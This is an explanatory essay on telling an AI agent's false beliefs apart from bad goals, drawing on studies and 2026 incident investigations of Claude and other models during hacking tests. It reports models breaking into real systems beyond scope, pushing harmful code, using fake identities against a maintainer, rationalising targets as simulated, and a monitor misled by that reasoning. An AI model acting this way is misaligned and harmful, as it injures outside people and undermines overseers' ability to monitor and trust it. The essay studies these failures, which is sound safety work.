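Language models can also fail to act on their beliefs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on a grid where it had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The study estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activations and its values from its choices, then measured how much value its actions lost compared with the best action given those beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 when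 it reasoned first, so a single λ would not suit both conditions. In three of the failures examined, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

Some of the measured loss is probably estimation error. When the model reasoned before acting, the inferred values predicted only 45% of its actions in held-out cases, with four options to choose from. An average is also the wrong figure for λ, because it hides the largest losses.

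### Worst cases and likely cases

The bounds allow for every world model that fits the data, however odd. An observer who thinks some of these models are more plausible than others can often make a useful forecast without ruling any of them out.

Suppose the observer has no idea how the AI expects patients with low blood pressure to respond once the drug raises it. For each treatment separately, the observer considers every recovery rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. There is then a 7/9 (78%) probability that B is the better treatment according to the AI's world model. The observer can reasonably bet that the AI will choose B, but can't guarantee that it will never choose A.

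However, the 78% depends partly on the prior, and no amount of data from the original hospital could correct it. The figure is an average over world models that all predict exactly the same records, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The observer needs a reason from outside this data to favour some of the models over others.

Knowing what the AI believes about cause and effect could make its choice predictable. If it believes that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, it must expect patients on the second drug to do as well as those who already had high blood pressure. It would then expect half the patients to recover with A and all of them with B, so it would certainly choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption, that some recorded variable accounts for the link between blood pressure and recovery, also tightens the bounds.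 Either assumption has to be true of the AI's world model, even if it is already true of the patients.

There is some evidence that simple assumptions about beliefs predict the answers of capable language models well. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains, including screening patients for chronic kidney disease. Some questions asked how likely the disease was. Others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient if missing a case were twice as bad as a false alarm. For each case, they used some of the model's answers to infer its degree of belief, a single number, and then used that number to predict the other answers.

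For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They remained accurate on types of question and whole domains that were not used to fit the method. Weaker models were much less predictable, and some changed their decisions when the same choice was presented as a bet. Asking the best models for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all their answers.

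Smolin and Wilder's observer had an advantage over the one in the medical example because it saw the model's other answers about the case it was predicting. Their tests also covered only single yes-or-no decisions, and no test changed how the world worked. The results support asking a capable AI what it expects to happen to patients on the second drug, but they don't show that its answer would match its actions.

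### Watching the agent respond to changes

The observer could also see how the AI responds to a series of changes, instead of watching it only in its training environment. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains a theorem by Richens and Everitt that uses this idea. If the observer knows the agent's utility, they can infer what it believes from the point at which it switches from one action to another.

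Suppose the AI learns that a random share of patients will receive the second drug, and it has to pick one treatment for everybody. With the first world model, it picks B whatever the share. With the second, B is 0.2 better for patients without the drug and 0.4 worse for patients with it, so the AI switches to A once more than a third of patients receive the drug. An observer who did not know the 0.4 could work it out from the switch. At one third, there are twice as many patients without the drug as with it, so B's harm to each patient with the drug must be twice its 0.2 benefit to each patient without it.

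Richens and Everitt proved that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, an observer can recover an approximate causal model this way from any agent that performs nearly optimally under a wide range of changes. The proof assumes that the observer can query the agent's exact policy without limit. Levine lists the number of ordinary observations needed as an open problem. The observer must also know the agent's utility, since behaviour alone cannot reveal both a goal and a world model.

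Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals and leave the environment as it is. Their observer offers the agent a choice between two chains of subgoals and infers from its first move which chain it is more likely to complete. If the agent can handle chains of n subgoals and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as an ideal agent, the observer can recover each transition probability P with an error of at most

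√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with 50% probability and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 11 percentage points with 51 subgoals and 5 with 201. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, a similar method gave low average errors even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes.

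This helps to predict what the agent will do with new goals, but it may not help with the second drug. An agent can plan perfectly for any goal in its usual environment without knowing which of two correlated variables causes the other. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment takes more causal knowledge than pursuing a new goal in a familiar one. An observer who wants to know how the AI will respond to interventions therefore has to show it some, or at least describe them to it.

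### Rational choices from a wrong world model

The medical AI had true beliefs about its training environment. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that also choose rationally but whose world models cannot represent the truth. It uses a later version of the economic theory of agents with mistaken models, in which an agent settles on the available belief closest to the data in KL divergence. The agent's actions determine what data it sees, so a false belief can lead it to act in ways that never reveal the error.

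One of the agents is an assistant that wants approval and can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them honestly. Under its world model, if agreeing wins approval with probability θ, honesty must win approval with probability 1 − θ.

Suppose users actually approve of honest corrections 80% of the time and of agreement 70% of the time. An assistant that always agrees sees 70% approval, concludes that honesty would get only 30%, and carries on agreeing. One that is always honest sees 80% approval, concludes that agreement would get 20%, and stays honest. Both are doing what their beliefs recommend. The long-run result depends on the two approval rates:

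| Approval of honesty | Approval of agreement | Assistant with a correct world model | Assistant with the single scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | Honest | Honest |
| 80% | 70% | Honest | Either, depending on how it starts |
| 40% | 30% | Honest | Switches back and forth |
| 40% | 70% | Agrees | Agrees |

With a correct world model, the assistant is honest whenever honesty gets more approval than agreement. With the single scale, honesty is the only lasting outcome if its approval rate is above 50% and the approval rate for agreement is below 50%.

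The assistant that always agrees is not grounded, because it is wrong about the action it doesn't take. An observer who assumes it has full knowledge would see it repeatedly choose 70% approval over 80% and conclude that it values agreement for its own sake. That observer would expect it to go back to agreeing after being forced to be honest for a while. But once honest answers made up more than 40% of its experience, the assistant would believe honesty was the better policy and stay honest.

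A second agent chooses between honesty, which is worth 10, and deception, which is worth 100 if it succeeds and −100 if the agent is caught. Deception has the higher expected value if the chance of being caught is below 45%. Suppose the true chance is 80%, but the agent cannot believe in any chance above 10%. However often it is caught, it keeps deceiving, because it expects deception to be worth 80 on average when the true average is −60. An agent that cannot believe in a chance below 90% would stay honest even if it would never be caught. Xu and colleagues conclude that raising the real risk of detection will not deter an agent whose world model cannot represent that risk.

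They tested both models on language models from six families. In the first test, the language models chose repeatedly between agreement and honesty and could see their ten most recent results. They were reliably honest only where the theory predicted it, and they switched most often when both approval rates were low. A much simpler rule, to repeat an action that has just won approval and otherwise switch, would produce a broadly similar pattern, so the results don't show that the language models had put honesty and agreement on a single scale.

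In the second test, models meant to underestimate the risk of detection deceived almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain. Models meant to overestimate it almost never deceived, even when detection was impossible. But Xu and colleagues set these beliefs through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The models may have been following instructions about how to regard the risk, so this result is weaker evidence than finding such fixed beliefs in a model that hadn't been told what to believe.

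## AI agents told that their targets were simulated: false belief or bad goal

The models in Xu and colleagues' second test acted on the information about detection risk in their instructions, but nobody could tell whether they believed it. The same doubt arose in a more serious setting in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic tested its Claude models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. The testers told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration mistake gave the models access, and in four incidents they entered the systems of real outside organisations.

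Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July 2026, after reviewing about 141,000 test runs. It added the fourth in September, in a longer analysis called *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In that analysis, Anthropic tried to infer what the models were trying to do and to whom they thought they were doing it. Researchers at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studied a separate case, read the models' written reasoning, asked the models questions, and replayed parts of the runs with some of the facts changed. Neither organization ran an inverse-planning algorithm.

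### One intrusion, two agents

The models may have had an acceptable goal, to complete an exercise, and a false belief that nobody real was involved. Or they may have given so little weight to harm that they would have acted the same way whether or not they believed the targets were real.

Suppose finishing the task is worth 1 to an agent and stopping is worth nothing. Harming a real victim costs 10w, where w is the weight the agent gives to harm, and the agent thinks the target is real with probability p. Going ahead is then worth

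1 − 10pw

The table shows two agents that follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 5.

| Agent | p | w | Value of going ahead | Chance of going ahead | Chance once convinced the target is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful but mistaken | 2% | 1 | 0.8 | 98% | Almost 0 |
| Careless and well informed | 100% | 0.02 | 0.8 | 98% | 98% |

Only the product pw affects the choice, so watching the same exercise repeatedly would not distinguish the two agents. An observer who assumes the agent has full knowledge sets p to 1. Since the agent nearly always goes ahead, this observer infers that w is below 0.1 and that the agent hardly cares about harm.

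An observer who accepts that the agent put p at 2% would expect it to go ahead at any w below 5. This observer can't tell whether the agent is careful or careless, because an agent that is sure nobody can get hurt never has to weigh harm against its task.

The last column suggests a test, which is to change what the agent believes about the target and leave everything else alone.

### Taking the model's word for it

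In July, Anthropic took the second observer's position. In their reasoning, the models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, so the company concluded that they attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and said it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository. Researchers showed each piece of output the model had received during the run, without any context, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model described incoming evidence as simulated after 72% of its actions, clearly recognised it as real after only 1%, and did not address the question after the other 27%.

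Some of that gap is reasonable. The copies had not heard the testers say that everything was simulated, and someone who has heard this should need more evidence to conclude otherwise. But the run lasted more than 1,800 actions. If the model began with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each output was twice as likely if the system was real than if it was simulated, ten independent outputs would have made the odds about even. The model could keep believing in the simulation only by supposing that the simulation copied the internet almost perfectly.

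Researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers shortly after it had decided on the plan, in about 15% by action 250, and in almost none by the time it published the software. If the model had been learning from the evidence, it should have become more worried as the run went on.

### Changing the evidence

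Anthropic then edited the model's earlier inputs or reasoning and restarted the runs from chosen points. The results differed a lot between models.

| Model | Edit | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | Continued in about 45% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | Added signs of a real system | Continued in about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never used the original route, though it looked for a simulated one in 22% |
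| Internal research model | None | Backed off in 5.5% |
| Internal research model | Made the victim look fictional | Backed off in 0% |
| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | Backed off in 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Engaged the real system in 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was years old | Engaged it in 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Engaged it in 23%, almost always only to read |
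| Opus 4.7 | Added a message from the operator forbidding access | Engaged it in 0% |

The internal research model comes closest to the careful but mistaken agent. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and it stopped whenever the researchers wrote the right conclusion into its reasoning. But it was biased against reaching that conclusion by itself. When Anthropic replayed its deliberations, it decided 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

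Opus 4.7 shows how the test can mislead. The model already recognized that the target was real, stating so in 89% of its answers, and evidence of this made almost no difference. But in 75% of answers it wrongly claimed authority to enter the system, apparently because a real company shared a name with the fictional target. An observer who varied only the belief about reality would have seen carelessness and blamed the goal, when a false belief about permission explained much of the behavior. The model still bears some blame, because it hardly ever considered whether it had permission, and it always acknowledged that nobody had granted it when researchers asked who had.

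The results for Mythos 5 are harder to interpret. With added signs that the target was real, its reasoning mentioned that possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it carried on just as often. Anthropic treats this as evidence that knowing about possible harm was not enough to deter it. However, when researchers asked directly whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it admitted this only 17% of the time with the added signs, compared with 10% without them, and the margins of error overlapped. The added signs may therefore not have changed the relevant belief by much.

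The outright statement did change what Mythos 5 did. In the example's terms, an agent that goes ahead when it thinks there is an even chance of harm, but stops when it is certain of harm, has a w between 0.1 and 0.2. It cares about harm, but not enough to give up the task over a serious risk of it.

Neither belief nor goal explains another effect well. When a reminder that only the named systems were in scope came immediately before the next action, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays. When the model had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped at once in 40%. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues because it has been continuing. This resembles the puzzle solver who carried out a bad plan without reconsidering it.

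The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has studied it less closely. This model never called its surroundings simulated, but it nearly always treated the systems it entered as part of the exercise. It had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to give up, but the command for doing so did not work, and it tried seven more times during the run. An observer who saw only the intrusion would assume that the model could have stopped and preferred not to. Given a working command and a promise of no penalty, the internal research model also gave up in every replay that began when its original target had disappeared.

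### Telling the model that the victim is real

In a separate UK case, also from July 2026, AISI had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the safeguards against hacking. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real person's software project and used fake accounts to pressure that person. In August, AISI was still unsure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

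UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) summarises the follow-up, and the institute's technical report gives the numbers. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks, taken just before it submitted the code. They removed wording that described real people as simulated, then added between 0 and 16 facts indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated responses, running 25 replays at each of nine levels, or 225 per model.

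Mythos 5 continued the attack, either preparing or attempting it, in all 25 replays with 16 added facts, so the true rate is unlikely to be below about 89%. The rate did not fall as facts were added. When the researchers instead asked the model about the situation, about four added facts were enough for it to say, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

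A careful but mistaken agent would almost never have attacked after learning that the maintainer was real. The result is therefore evidence against an innocent mistake, and it is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own replays of Mythos 5 because the model's answers changed along with the facts. Five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked when they said that doing so would harm real people. But when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

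One further edit did work. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays, though they find even three worrying. The drop is as useful for inferring the model's goal as the attacks that remained. The instruction made a large difference, whereas sixteen facts about the victim in the same summary made none. This suggests that the agent gives some weight to what it has permission to do and much less to who gets hurt.

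### What the replays cannot settle

Telling a model something may not change what it believes. Suppose the added facts had moved the careful agent's p only from 2% to 5%. Going ahead would still be worth 0.5, and the agent would still go ahead 92% of the time, about 23 of 25 replays. The researchers would see almost no change and could easily conclude that the agent did not care about harm.

Asking the model is meant to guard against this, but the belief it reports may not be the one that guides its actions. Its belief can also change after it answers. Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 replays with 16 added facts, and it called the maintainer simulated more and more often as it worked. By the time it attacked, its own reasoning may have led it to reject what it had accepted at the start.

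Answers also depend on the audience. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% of answers that the researchers described as private notes. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time.

Like Okcu and colleagues, Anthropic also examined the model's internal activations, to avoid relying on self-report. It used a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated in 234 of its actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence because the tool's descriptions are sometimes made up.

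### A belief that serves the goal

Both organisations eventually explained the behaviour by saying that the model forms a false belief partly because the belief lets it finish the task. This explanation, which Järviniemi and colleagues call motivated reasoning and Anthropic calls biased reasoning, fits neither agent in the example.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's responses, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers often use such assistants, so the file is about as likely with a real maintainer as with a simulated one, and by Bayes' rule it should leave the odds roughly unchanged. Another reason, in 12% of responses, was that the clocks showed the year 2026, which was correct. Every invalid reason the researchers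 recorded favoured a simulation, whereas random errors would have favoured each answer some of the time.

This is a problem for inverse planning, which usually treats an agent's goal and beliefs as separate unknowns. If the goal shapes the beliefs, an observer who changes p cannot assume it will stay changed, because the agent will look for reasons to lower it again. Unlike the careful agent's false belief, which excuses it, a belief that an agent adopted because it was convenient is itself evidence about the agent's goal.

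The bias can also mislead an observer who reads the model's reasoning. Anthropic tested a monitoring system, built on another Claude model, on the records of the incidents. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it couldn't see Mythos 5's reasoning, but about 1% when it could, because it concluded from the talk of a simulation that no one was at risk. Hiding the reasoning doesn't always help, though. With the internal research model, the monitor noticed the harm only because the model had mentioned it in its reasoning, and found nothing in the actions alone.

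The link to finishing the task is less certain. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them complete their work, but they had little information about the training. Anthropic, which had that information, found no single cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning occurred in about 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes and did not become more common during training.

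### Better goals, or better guesses about the test?

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises, between two and five times each, to see how common the behaviour was. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and what reason it mostly gave when it didn't.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for holding back |
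|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

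Claude models newer than Mythos 5 did much better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Just as a false belief could explain a model's bad behavior, the belief that it is being graded could explain its good behavior, even if its goal is the same as before.

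Simulated tests are also hard to interpret because a model that calls its target simulated is right. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its results were fabricated, so its 32% rate is weak evidence of how it would treat someone it thought was real. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Opus 5's 31% is far above the institute's 1%, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, including faking an identity. Neither figure reliably predicts how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

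Anthropic responded to the UK findings on the day they were published in October. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counted unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". This was a harsher judgement than in July, when the company blamed the earlier incidents largely on faulty test arrangements.

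XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute still disagree about whether newer models improved because of training or because they were aware of being tested. Anthropic's September analysis gives some support to the training explanation, since adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. The institute's researchers say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the models' awareness of being tested was rising too.

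Two models can both have perfect scores and still be likely to behave differently in future. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver harmful code, but Opus 5.5 mostly said that doing so would be wrong or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly said that it would not work. If these were their real reasons, an easier target would not change what Opus 5.5 does, but GPT-5.5 might well try to deliver the code.
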